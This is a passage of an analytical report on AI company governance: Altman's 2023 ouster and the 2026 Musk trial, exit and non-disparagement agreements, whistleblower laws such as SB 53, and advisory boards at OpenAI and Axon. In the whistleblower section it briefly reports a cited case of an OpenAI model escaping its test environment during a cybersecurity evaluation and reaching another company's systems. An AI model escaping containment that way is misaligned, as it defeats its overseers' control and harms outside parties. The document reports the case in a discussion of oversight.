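| Altman falsely told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted a new model from safety review | Murati, in testimony | She said she had checked with the company's top lawyer |
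| Altman released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review | Molo, who asked an expert witness to assume it | Sutskever testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through review |
| Altman created a "toxic culture of lying" | Molo, in a question to Altman | McCauley had described a "toxic culture" in which others copied dishonest behaviour; Altman did not recognise Molo's wording |
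| Altman lied to other directors to get Toner off the board | Toner, in her podcast interview | Sutskever testified that he had discussed her removal with Altman, but did not remember the details |

Musk's lawyers had hired Schizer, the expert in the second row. He said that a board could not accept a release without a safety review, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was describing directors' duties assuming Molo's facts were true, and he did not know whether they were.

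Murati's testimony is better evidence, but it supports a narrower claim. She described a review by the Deployment Safety Board, an internal committee that examined models before release. If her account is accurate, Altman misled a senior colleague about whether a model needed the committee's approval. That would not show that OpenAI released the model without approval, or that anyone was harmed.

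### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman was leaving. It said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made the directors' job harder (Fortune, 2023). The announcement contained no examples. The board made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as its chair. It expected Brockman to stay on as president, but he resigned within hours. Three more employees left the same day, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

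Over the weekend the directors lost control of events. McCauley testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were calling employees and describing an "evil coup". Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back. Sutskever said the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI employees, would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the idea, and the talks ended almost immediately.

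On Sunday the directors decided not to bring Altman back and appointed another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming company Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, as Good Morning America reported.

On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Sutskever, who had voted for Altman's dismissal three days earlier, also signed and said publicly that he regretted his part in it.

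Late on Tuesday 21 November, the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Brockman also came back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, while D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, joined the board as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined as a director. Altman regained his own seat in March 2024, after an outside law firm had reviewed his dismissal.

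### Why the staff's threat worked

The dismissal was lawful, and nobody could have forced the directors to reverse it. But if they had refused and everyone who signed the letter had left, they would have kept full legal control of an organisation with about 70 employees. The signatories' ability to leave gave them real authority over OpenAI, even though the board held formal authority.

A threat to resign is usually weak because an employee who leaves alone gives up a salary and shares and cannot take the team along. Microsoft's offer meant employees would lose much less, since whole teams could move together, under the same managers, to a company that already supplied OpenAI with computing power. The threat also became more credible as more people signed. An employee who was unsure about Altman might still have signed on Monday afternoon, because staying with a few dozen colleagues would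 have been riskier than leaving with hundreds.

Employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been preparing to let them sell some of their shares to investors at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. If the company had collapsed, the sale would have too. This gave employees a strong reason to want a quick settlement, though it does not prove that they signed for the money. Many admired Altman, and the board had not told them what he had done wrong.

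Investors could not vote against the directors, but OpenAI needed their money. It had created its for-profit arm because donations would not cover the computing power its research needed. A board that drove investors away would have had to find billions of dollars elsewhere or give up competing with Google. Musk's lawyers argued at the trial that OpenAI could have raised much more from donors, but even if they were right, it could not have done so in a weekend.

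Holding firm might also have defeated the directors' purpose. Sutskever testified that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed, Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission. A charity that exists to make AI safe could reasonably prefer closing to building something dangerous. But if OpenAI had closed that weekend, its research would have continued inside Microsoft, which answers to its shareholders, and the nonprofit would have had no control over it.

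The employees may have been bluffing. Microsoft would have had to absorb hundreds of highly paid people at once, and some might have stayed or gone to other companies. But the directors could only find out by risking the whole organisation. Murati testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

The case fits part of the prediction drawn earlier from Aghion and Tirole's model, that a board with strong legal powers but poor information will act late and on weak evidence. The model does not explain why the directors then lost, because it assumes that a decision by the person in charge will take effect. OpenAI's directors needed the staff's cooperation both to inform their decision and to carry it out. This gave the staff leverage, which they used against the board, whereas Google's employees had used the same kind of leverage against a choice made by executives.

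### The case the board never made in public

The directors had much more material than their announcement suggested. Sutskever had written them a 52-page memo, at the request of one or more of the independent directors, in which he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever confirmed at the trial that he had written it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026).

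None of this reached the employees during the crisis. Even Murati, whom the board had just put in charge, pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Fortune (2023) reported that Toner still declined to discuss specific incidents when she spoke to *The Wall Street Journal* three weeks later. She said that the company had used an "intimidation tactic" to get her to restore Altman. The public did not hear her complaints in detail until 2024. Some former employees who might have supported her had signed exit agreements not to criticise the company.

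The board had some reasons to keep the memo private. Most of Sutskever's screenshots had come from Murati, so publishing them could have exposed her as a source just as she took over the company. Sutskever had sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he had kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

The complaint was also hard to explain. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" and that the directors had acted on a pattern of behaviour. A pattern can be good evidence even if no single incident is. Suppose a director thinks there is a 10% chance that an executive is misleading the board, and that a particular kind of incident is twice as likely if he is. One such incident raises the probability to 18%, and five raise it to 78%. Employees who hear about none of the incidents have no reason to change their minds.

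The calculation assumes that the five incidents are independent evidence. If all five reports come from one person, who might be mistaken or have a grievance, they are much weaker evidence. The memo had this weakness. Sutskever testified that he had relied on Murati for many of its claims and had not checked them with other people it named, including the lawyer at the centre of the dispute about safety review. He said that checking with them had not occurred to him. He later came to regard second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

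### Did the directors defeat themselves?

The directors' critics have a strong case that a better-prepared board could have won. Sutskever himself called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had thought about replacing Altman for at least a year but did not expect employees to feel strongly either way. The directors had no permanent successor ready, and their first interim chief executive wanted Altman to stay.

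A more careful board could have hired a law firm to interview executives and collect documents before the vote. It could have warned Microsoft shortly before the announcement and given employees two or three examples without identifying a source. These steps might not have prevented a revolt, but they would have given undecided employees something to weigh against their loyalty to Altman.

Each step also carried a risk. A formal investigation would have been hard to hide from Altman, who sat on the board and could have rallied his supporters earlier. If Toner had left and her successor had supported Altman, the board would have split three to three. That risk may explain some of the board's haste, especially since Sutskever testified that he had discussed Toner's removal with Altman and at one point supported it.

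That discussion was about a paper Toner had co-written in October 2023, which compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Sutskever thought that publishing it was close to inappropriate for a director. His view is understandable, since directors normally try not to help a competitor. But OpenAI's directors had a duty to a mission as well as to a business, and an overseer who is not allowed to publicly compare the company with its rivals is less useful to the public.

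The board acted in secret partly because it depended on Altman, and that secrecy weakened its case. Directors who trust their chief executive can ask managers for documents openly, but Toner and her colleagues thought they had to gather evidence without his knowledge, from executives who were afraid of being found out. The secrecy explains why they prepared so badly for what came next, but not why they made so little use of the evidence they had.

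### What the law firm's review concluded

After Altman returned, OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine what had happened. The lawyers started in December 2023, conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and reported in March 2024. The old board had not investigated on that scale before dismissing him.

In its summary of WilmerHale's review, OpenAI said Altman's dismissal had resulted from a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between him and the old board. It said the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". WilmerHale also criticised the directors for moving quickly, giving important parties no warning, making no full inquiry and offering Altman no chance to answer their concerns.

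Taylor, the new chair, told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith but had not foreseen some of the instability that followed, according to O'Brien and Hadero. He also said that concerns about product safety or security had not caused the dismissal.

The finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal does not show that the directors were wrong to distrust him. A board can have good reasons to replace a chief executive without being obliged to, and directors have discretion for such cases. The finding that they acted within that discretion does not show that they were right, either.

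The review is hard to judge further because OpenAI published only a summary, as OODA Loop (2024) noted. Outsiders had to rely on the company's account of an inquiry into whether its chief executive had been candid. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had not taken part in the dismissal, and Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence. But the new board had already decided to work with Altman, and the same announcement expressed full confidence in him.

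### The defence of Altman

Altman told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the Board," and said he felt bad about the misunderstandings. He accepted that trust had broken down and that there had been "a big difference of opinion". When Molo asked whether people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied that he had heard people say so, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

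A misunderstanding is more plausible for some incidents than for others. A chief executive might honestly fail to see that a product launch needed the board's attention. He is less likely to misunderstand whether the legal department has exempted a model from review, though Altman might have misremembered or misheard what the lawyers told him.

Murati's testimony supports both sides. She said that Altman had told different people opposite things, created chaos and sometimes deceived her. But Techyes reported that she also wanted him to remain chief executive and called her criticism "completely management related". She had asked Altman to lead clearly and not undermine her work. In *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Field thought that the documents Murati produced mostly made her story more confusing. During the crisis, she exchanged messages with Altman,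 who asked her how things were going.

Toner said in December 2023 that the dismissal had been about trust. The directors' complaint was that they could not rely on the information they needed to oversee the company, which would include information about dangerous products, so this was not a case of a board trying to stop a dangerous product. Concerns about trust and safety can overlap, however. Murati, for example, saw the false statement about safety review as a management problem.

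OpenAI also disputed Musk's wider claim that it had put profit before safety. Jeremy Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher who joined the board in August 2024 and chairs its safety committee, testified that this had not been his experience and that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety. His evidence is relevant to how the company behaves now, but he was not a director in 2023 and could not say what Altman had told the old board.

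Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until 2024, testified that she had worried the directors who replaced Toner and McCauley lacked the same kind of safety experience. OpenAI later dissolved her team, and she left.

### What the 2026 verdict decided

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to reject Musk's claims. They unanimously found that he had sued too late because, when he filed the case in 2024, he had known about the alleged conduct for longer than the three-year limit. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the case. One of Musk's lawyers said he would appeal.

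The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure by becoming a for-profit business (Fortune, 2026). It also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its charitable duties, or whether Musk's own conduct should have barred his claims, as OpenAI argued, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. ABC News reported that the judge had warned the lawyers at the start that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence".

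OpenAI's victory over Musk therefore does not show that Altman was honest with the directors or that Toner and McCauley testified falsely. A ruling on the merits might not have settled those questions either, because Musk had sued over the use of OpenAI's charitable assets, and the court did not have to decide whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman.

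## What do secrecy and non-disparagement agreements do to oversight?

Some former OpenAI employees who might have supported the directors' complaints about Sam Altman had promised not to criticise the company. Such promises can weaken an ethics board even when its own members haven't made them, because the board loses witnesses who no longer depend on the company's managers. If the members have also signed such agreements, they may be unable to tell anyone that the company ignored their advice.

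### What each kind of agreement protects

A non-disclosure agreement is a contract not to reveal confidential information. Companies often have good reasons to ask for one. An ethics board member might see medical records, a product plan that competitors would copy, or a security flaw that criminals could exploit before engineers fix it.

A non-disparagement agreement is a contract not to criticise a company, even with true or public information. It protects the company's reputation and can help two sides settle a dispute and stop attacking each other in public. But defamation law weakens the case for it, because companies already have a remedy against damaging falsehoods. The agreement mostly adds protection from true statements and honest opinions.

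Suppose a company shows a board member the results of a failed safety test and then releases the product anyway. A non-disclosure agreement would stop her from publishing the results, but she might still be free to call the release reckless. A non-disparagement agreement would stop her from calling it reckless even if a newspaper had already printed the results. A broad non-disclosure agreement can have much the same effect if it treats the board's own advice as confidential.

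### What an override costs the company

An advisory board that fails to persuade managers has little leverage left except the chance that customers, employees or regulators will learn it was overruled and make the company regret it.

A simple model shows when the risk of exposure is enough to make a company follow its board's unwelcome advice. Let *G* be what the company gains by overriding the board, *L* what it loses if the override becomes known, and *p* the chance that it does. The company follows the advice when *p* × *L* exceeds *G*. If *G* is 10 and *L* is 40, the threshold is a 25% chance of exposure. A company that sees a 10% chance expects to lose 4 and overrides the board, while one that sees a 50% chance expects to lose 20 and complies.

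Secrecy and non-disparagement agreements lower *p*, the chance that an override becomes public. Suppose eight board members know about an override and each has an independent 10% chance of disclosing it. The chance that at least one does is 57%, so the company complies with the board's advice. If six of them have signed agreements not to speak, the chance falls to 19% and the company goes ahead with the override. With three members free to speak, the chance would be 27%, just enough to make the company comply. Real members influence one another, so the exact numbers mean little, but a company may not need to silence every member to ignore the board.

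Non-disparagement agreements can also lower *L*, because the fact that a company rejected advice is less damaging if nobody who understood the advice is allowed to explain why it was right.

Publicity cannot always substitute for binding power. If *L* were only 8, the company would go ahead even if it were certain to be found out. *L* could easily be that low if the company's customers did not care about the issue or had no other supplier.

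### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement that banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign it, or who signed and broke it, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

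Companies sometimes offer departing staff extra money in return for silence. OpenAI's terms were harsher because employees stood to lose pay they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

In a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling it, and said that he hadn't known about the provision but should have. OpenAI's failure to carry out the threat is only a partial defence, because a threat can persuade people to sign without being carried out.

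On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from their non-disparagement agreements, according to Bloomberg News' *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The release applied to one-directional agreements, in which only the employee had promised to stay quiet. The LessWrong post *OpenAI Fallout* questioned whether every former employee had received the message, and pointed out that anyone still under contract could not say so.

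Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, in a letter of 1 July 2024. They alleged that OpenAI had required employees to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and had barred them from taking government whistleblower rewards, according to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024). Senator Chuck Grassley obtained the letter and wrote to Altman on 1 August that the agreements might be stifling legally protected disclosures to regulators (Grassley, 2024). OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*.

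### Why a board suffers when former employees stay silent

OpenAI's exit agreements bound departing employees, not its directors, but they still mattered for the board's oversight because former employees can be unusually good sources. Former employees know how the company works and no longer need a manager's approval to keep a job or win a promotion. A board that hears only from current staff will mostly hear what those staff can safely say.

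The agreements may not have covered a private conversation with a director, but few people would risk millions of dollars to find out. Talking to an outside ethics board would have been even riskier. Current employees also had reason to be careful if they knew what they would have to sign when they left.

The ban on mentioning the agreement made matters worse. Disclosure theory suggests that a board should be suspicious of silence only if it knows that somebody has something to disclose. When former employees are forbidden to say that they have signed anything, a board cannot tell who is content and who is afraid to speak. If Altman really did not know about the provision, directors who relied on him for information had little chance of learning about it.

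The problem extended beyond OpenAI. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, complaining that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". In November 2026, Google DeepMind researchers bound by non-disclosure agreements were still asking for freedom to discuss AI's risks in public, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

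Money can discourage people from leaving to speak out even when nothing forbids criticism. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who publicly warned about the dangers of AI after resigning from Anthropic in 2026, gave up equity to leave.

### What whistleblower law protects

For private-sector workers, American whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct. This leaves a large gap, because many dangerous uses of AI are legal. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government.

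The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, partly filled the gap when the governor approved it in September 2025. Any employee can now report a developer for breaking the bill's rules, for instance by making false statements about catastrophic risk or failing to follow its own published safety framework. Employees whose job involves managing the risk of serious safety incidents can also report a catastrophic risk even if the developer hasn't broken any law.

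SB 53 sets a high threshold for what counts as a catastrophic risk. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. Employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. SB 53 does not explicitly protect employees who go public, even when the danger is imminent.

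SB 53 requires large developers to give these safety employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and send quarterly summaries to officers and directors, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Directors should therefore hear about some problems that a chief executive would rather not mention. But the summaries need not go to an outside ethics board, and LawAI points out that the law does not stop a company from putting the reporting channel under an executive who might be the subject of a complaint.

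OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* explains that a company cannot use a non-disclosure or non-disparagement agreement to remove SB 53's protections. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is small for a large developer, since only those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large. An employee's lawsuit for damages is a more serious deterrent.

Senator Grassley introduced a broader bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for that danger. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

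The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not enacted them when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. In October three members of the House introduced a separate bill to protect whistleblowers at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026).

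### Are board members covered?

California's law protects employees, which leaves out most members of outside ethics boards. The federal bill would cover some of them. It defines an employer as someone who pays for work, so coverage depends partly on whether the company pays the board member.

| Person | SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Employee on an internal ethics board | Yes, but only those with safety duties for dangers that break no law | Yes |
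| Paid outside adviser | No | Probably, as an independent contractor |
| Unpaid outside adviser | No | Probably not |
| Director who is not an employee | No | Unclear; the bill does not mention directors |
| Employee of an outside testing organisation | No | Probably not, unless the developer also pays that person directly |

An American adviser who received a fee like the one DeepMind Health paid its reviewers would therefore have a better claim under the federal bill than an unpaid member of Google's council. This is odd, because refusing payment is one way for an adviser to show independence.

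*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending whistleblower protection to anyone to whom a company has given access to a non-public AI system or related safety information under a written agreement. The proposal is meant mainly for outside testers, but its wording would also suit ethics boards. A non-disclosure agreement could then serve as proof that the person who signed it qualifies for protection. The proposal would also protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is serious and imminent.

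### How much confidentiality does a board need?

The best argument for non-disclosure agreements is that without them a company will not share anything sensitive. DeepMind Health's reviewers had signed none, so they could not be told about confidential plans at Alphabet. Employees may also be more willing to talk to a board that can keep their names secret. And in the model above, a company can avoid the consequences of publicly overriding its board by never asking for advice.

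What a board gives up by accepting secrecy depends on the kind of advice it offers. Suppose ten problems arise in a year, and each exposed override would cost the company 40 units. A board under strict agreements learns about nine of the problems, but each override has only a 10% chance of being exposed. A board that can speak freely learns about four, but the chance of exposure is 50%.

If ignoring the advice gains the company 3 each time, the secretive board changes nine decisions and the outspoken board changes four. If the gain is 10, the secretive board changes none and the outspoken board still changes four. Strict secrecy may therefore be acceptable for a board that suggests inexpensive improvements, such as a clearer warning in an app, but it is a poor choice for one that may need to oppose a profitable launch.

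An agreement can protect a company's secrets without hiding when it overrides the board. The most useful term would let the board publish its conclusions but not the data behind them. The board could announce that it had advised against a release and that the company had gone ahead, without revealing how the product worked. Readers could not check the board's reasoning, and the company might reply that the board had misunderstood the evidence. But the public would very likely learn of an override, which is what the model requires.

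A notice period gives the company time to correct mistakes or fix a security flaw before the board publishes. Five working days, which DeepMind Health's panel accepted, is reasonable for most purposes. Thirty days would be too long if the company planned to launch in two weeks, because the public would learn of the board's objection only after the launch. To prevent this, the agreement could delay the launch until the notice period ends, or let the board publish immediately in an emergency.

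The board should also have a right to report to a regulator and share the data. This would help when the evidence is too sensitive to publish but is needed to judge the problem. If the regulator can order changes, overriding the board has consequences for the company even if the public never hears about it. The right is much less useful where the regulator cannot act, and LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if a company has not broken the law. Current law does not protect most outside advisers, so their contracts would have to include the right and a promise not to remove them for using it.

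None of these terms requires a non-disparagement agreement, and it is hard to see why an overseer should ever sign one. The company should also publish any agreement its board members sign. If outsiders know that a board is free to announce its objections, the board's silence about a release is some evidence that it did not object.

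## What happens when a company overrides advice it is free to ignore?

OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI and the ethics board at Axon, the police equipment company, each advised against a product. Both companies decided to go ahead anyway, then later backed down. By then other people had objected too, so it is hard to say how much the advice mattered. Axon has since returned to a technology that its board had persuaded it to give up.

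### OpenAI's council and the erotic mode

OpenAI announced its council on 14 October 2025. The eight members, who studied subjects such as child development, mental health and how people use computers, would advise on how ChatGPT and the video app Sora affect people's well-being. "We remain responsible for the decisions we make," the company wrote in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). It had said much the same six weeks earlier in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), so the members knew their advice would not be binding.

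Before the formal launch, OpenAI had already asked individual members which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. The company says their answers shaped the tone of the messages.

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, The Decoder's summary of an investigation by *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that he had not warned his employees. The council had therefore probably not discussed the announcement.

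OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, and the members unanimously objected. They warned that users could become unhealthily dependent on the chatbot and that children would find ways to reach the erotic content. One member pointed to people who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company told the council it would go ahead anyway.

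The advice was harder to follow because Altman had publicly promised the feature three months earlier, and changing course would have meant admitting a mistake. If OpenAI had consulted the council in September, it could have dropped the idea without anyone noticing.

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for disagreeing with part of the advice. Altman wanted to "treat adult users like adults" and said the company was not "the elected moral police of the world". It planned to allow only text, which a spokesperson described as smut rather than pornography, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Mental health experts can explain how an erotic chatbot might harm adults, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk adults may accept for themselves.

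This argument does not apply to children. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages with software instead of requiring proof of identity, and at one point the software misidentified about 12% of minors as adults. Around 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week, so that error rate could have given about 12 million of them access to erotic conversations. Many would never have tried to start one, but even a 1% error rate would have given a million access.

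OpenAI told the *Journal* that its software met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. Both statements may be true, but an error rate that is acceptable for a small website can expose a very large number of children on a service as large as ChatGPT.

Anyone who studies teenagers could have predicted that some would get past an age check, so the council did not need secret information to see this problem. Its warning was specific, unanimous and early enough to matter. The obstacle in January was that OpenAI could ignore the warning, and better access to documents would probably not have changed that.

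Some employees had similar worries, warning of compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content, and chats that replaced real relationships. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* reports that Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president for product policy, had opposed the plan before OpenAI dismissed her in early January. She called the allegation of discrimination "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised, and there is no direct evidence that it did. But employees who shared her view of the erotic mode might still have become more cautious.

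### Why did OpenAI shelve it?

OpenAI first planned to release the erotic mode in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the release again, saying it wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users but still planned to release the feature. The *Journal* then published its detailed account of the council's objections. In late March the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved the project indefinitely.

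OpenAI said it would do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding what to do. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes several other pressures on the company at the time. The table shows why each might have mattered and why it is hard to call any of them the cause.

| Pressure | Why it may have mattered | Reason for doubt |
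|---|---|---|
| The council's objection | OpenAI's stated reason for waiting matched the council's concern about emotional dependence | OpenAI kept working on the feature after hearing it |
| Errors in age checks | Many minors could have reached erotic chats, and some US states require websites to verify age | OpenAI defended the software's accuracy |
| Problems in training | Models trained on sexual material also described illegal acts, which engineers struggled to filter out | This explains a delay better than an indefinite halt |
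| Employees | Some doubted that erotica served OpenAI's mission | Some had objected before the company decided to continue |
| Investors | Some saw a risk to OpenAI's reputation for a "relatively small upside" | The evidence comes from anonymous sources |
| Lawsuits | At least eight blamed ChatGPT for contributing to users' deaths | OpenAI was already facing such claims when it announced the feature |
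| A change of strategy | OpenAI closed Sora the same week and was concentrating on its main products | This does not explain why it wanted research on harm |

Investors and employees probably had more influence than the council. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reports that their objections were decisive, and Android Authority also attributes the decision to halt adult mode to them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, people inside the company had discussed scrapping the project altogether. OpenAI could not easily replace its staff or investors, while the council could withhold only its approval.

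However, the pressures were connected. An investor who feared for OpenAI's reputation had more reason to worry once newspapers were quoting "sexy suicide coach". The council may also have given employees better arguments, or made them more confident in those they already had. In either case, the advice would have helped to change the decision even though it failed to persuade managers in January.

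OpenAI had already postponed the release when the *Journal* published its detailed account, so the article cannot have caused the delay unless the company knew it was coming. The article might have helped turn the delay into an indefinite halt. Internal messages could settle how much publicity mattered if they showed when investors complained and whether those investors mentioned the council.

OpenAI has not revived the feature. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date, and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI began moving everyone it could identify as under 18 to a version of ChatGPT that avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings. This addresses part of the council's concern, but only for teenagers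 whose age OpenAI detects.

The council has also shrunk. By June 2026 OpenAI's web page listed six members and no longer included Andrew Przybylski, a psychologist at Oxford, or Sara Johansen, a psychiatrist. Johansen appears to have joined the company, since OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) names a Dr Sara Johansen as its head of mental health and well-being product policy. OpenAI has given no public reason for Przybylski's absence.

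An expert who joins the company may have more influence than she had as an outside adviser. But advisers who see a council as a route to a job have a reason not to annoy the company. Nothing suggests that this softened the council's advice on the erotic mode, which was highly critical.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an ethics board in 2018 to advise on the use of AI in policing. Wade and Yokoi (2022) write that the board worked closely with the company at first and led it to reconsider several new products.

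In June 2019, Axon's ethics board advised the company not to put face recognition on its body cameras. The board thought the technology was not reliable enough and worked less well for some groups than for others, which could lead police officers to stop or arrest the wrong person. Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being.

The advisory board's advice to hold off on face recognition may have kept the technology out of wide use, since Axon sold cameras to many police forces, but Axon gave up fairly little by following it. San Francisco had banned its police from using face recognition the month before, and California suspended its use on police body cameras later that year. If Axon expected more such laws, it might have waited without the board's advice. The board may have mattered more by giving Axon a public standard that the technology would have to meet.

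The disagreement over drones was much harder to resolve. In 2022 Axon asked the board about a small police trial of a drone that carried a Taser. The members voted eight to four against it. A few weeks later, on 24 May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to stop attackers in schools. The project would also involve live surveillance. The board had considered the police trial but not this much broader plan.

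Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, argued that a drone could disable a gunman within a minute without killing anyone, and said he had made the idea public so that people could debate it. After a shooting in which police had waited more than an hour before confronting the attacker, many parents might have wanted to hear more about the idea. But Smith had time to ask the ethics board first, because the drone did not yet exist.

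Nine members resigned. According to Wade and Yokoi, they said they had urged Axon not to proceed, and they accused it of trying to profit from the shootings in Uvalde and Buffalo. Axon announced on 5 June that it was pausing the project. In its statement, it expressed regret that members had resigned before it could address their questions, so it already knew they were leaving.

The evidence that outside pressure changed the decision is better here than in OpenAI's case. Axon had heard the board's advice in May and gone ahead, then stopped three days after the announcement. That left no time for a new technical problem or a slow change of strategy. The main changes were the public criticism and the resignations, and their effects are difficult to separate because the resignations were a large part of the news.

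The project was also easy to pause because Axon had no finished drone to withdraw and no customers waiting for one. In the earlier model, a company deciding whether to override advice weighs its gain against the risk of exposure. Axon had little to gain in the short term, and exposure was suddenly certain.

### What resignation can achieve

Resigning is one of the few ways an adviser can put pressure on a company without breaking confidentiality. A member who leaves can signal that something is wrong even if she cannot say what, and the signal is more convincing when she gives something up by leaving. Wade and Yokoi ask whether paid advisers will "bite the hand that feeds them". Axon paid its board members, and nine of them resigned.

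A company can describe one resignation as a personal disagreement, but it has much more trouble explaining why most of a board has left at once. When Mike Bracken left DeepMind Health's review panel on his own, the panel carried on and its chair publicly disagreed with him. Alessandro Acquisti's withdrawal from Google's council added to the pressure but did not end the council.

A threat to resign is strongest just before board members carry it out. Members who resign lose their access to the company and can no longer advise on its next product. The members who stay are likely to be those who objected least, and the company can choose the replacements. Resignation may therefore stop one project but make the board less critical of later ones.

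Axon later created a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, had begun testing Axon body cameras that used face recognition to look for about 7,000 people on a watch list. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the old board before resigning, was concerned that Axon was proceeding without enough public debate or outside expert review.

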